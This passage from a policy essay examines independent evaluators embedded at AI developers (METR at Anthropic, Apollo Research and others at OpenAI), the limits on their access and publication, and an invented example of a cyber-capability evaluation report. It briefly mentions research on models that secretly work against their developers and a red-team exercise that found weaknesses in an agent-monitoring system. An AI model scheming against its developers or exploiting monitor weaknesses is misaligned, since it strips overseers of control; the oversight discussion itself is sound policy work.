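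On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some details would help malicious people or were commercially sensitive. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four partners. Apollo Research would study whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR would look for misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce would check OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire would study what happens inside the models. The table compares the two arrangements whose published terms are clearest. It draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and on the OpenAI and Apollo documents quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

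| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
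| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff; Apollo needs its attestation, or independent proof, to publish what they tell it |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's embedded team is not allowed to share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction protects the company's secrets, but fewer people can spot a mistake.

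Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot gave much more restricted access than he had described. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a research team. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the programme as a retreat. They had a grievance against the company, but the published terms support much of what they said.

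It is too early to say how well embedding works. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's latest risk report. It also includes an account of how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. No report on the list is identified as the work of the embedded team at Anthropic. Both programmes are voluntary, so either company could end its own. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries, but only from 2028.

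### A worked example

Suppose a government institute wants to report on whether a new AI model can break into company networks. It could publish most of what readers need while keeping the dangerous details secret. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the report | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model can take over a mid-sized company's network without expert help | Nothing |
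| Test design | A simulated network of 30 computers with no planted flaws and no active defenders; safeguards switched off; 24 hours per attempt | The network's layout and the software versions |
| Success rate | 9 of 20 attempts, against 2 of 20 for the previous model | Logs and working exploits |
| Uncertainty | A 95 per cent range of 26 to 66 per cent for the new model and 3 to 30 per cent for the old one | Nothing |
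| Dissent | Two of seven reviewers think active defenders would have stopped most attempts | Exploit details in the reviewers' notes |
| Omissions | The reason for each, the official responsible and a date for reconsidering it | The omitted material |

This goes further than UK AISI's published evaluations mainly by recording dissent and accounting for each omission. The 95 per cent range covers only the uncertainty that comes from making just 20 attempts. It does not allow for the chance that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, which is the two dissenters' concern.

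The report should bring other governments' estimates closer to the testers', though not all the way. In the earlier illustration, a tester who saw a strong result put the chance of danger at 50 per cent, while an outsider who heard only a warning put it at 14 per cent. Assume that the result has a probability of 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is harmless. The outsider now reads the report, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the hidden tasks were so easy that a harmless model would have done equally well. For him, the chance of seeing this result from a harmless model is

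0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The result is then about 3.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not, which raises his estimate from 10 to about 28 per cent. If reviewers he trusts examine the tasks and reduce his doubt to one in twenty, his estimate rises to about 42 per cent. A government that thinks the reviewers would approve anything should keep its estimate at about 28 per cent.

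The report would also help legislators. A senator could quote the success rate and ask a security researcher whether 24 hours was long enough. The rules forbid doing either with information from a classified briefing. The researcher could criticise the test for leaving out defenders or run a similar test on another model, but could not check whether the institute had scored the nine successes correctly. Unless officials also published the threshold for a covered frontier model, outsiders would not know whether 9 successes out of 20 was enough to trigger restrictions.

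The report would mostly ease governments' doubts about competence. Doubts about sincerity would depend on what the institute did next. If it published the same kind of report for American and Chinese models, including unimpressive results, Beijing would have less reason to think the institute chose only findings that suited Washington, but doubts about commitment would remain.

Readers would still have to trust whoever decided what to withhold. An official could hide an embarrassing fault in the test by calling it a dangerous detail. The institute could make this harder by announcing every test before it starts and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden tasks, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If it released the tasks two years later, readers could confirm that they were the originals. Until the release, this method would not let readers check whether the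 tasks were fair.

Reviewers who see everything can object sooner, provided the institute cannot stop them from speaking publicly. In June, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post, so readers could at least take that into account. A reviewer of a classified test would be in a weaker position than METR, because the government that wants the details kept secret can also revoke the reviewer's clearance.
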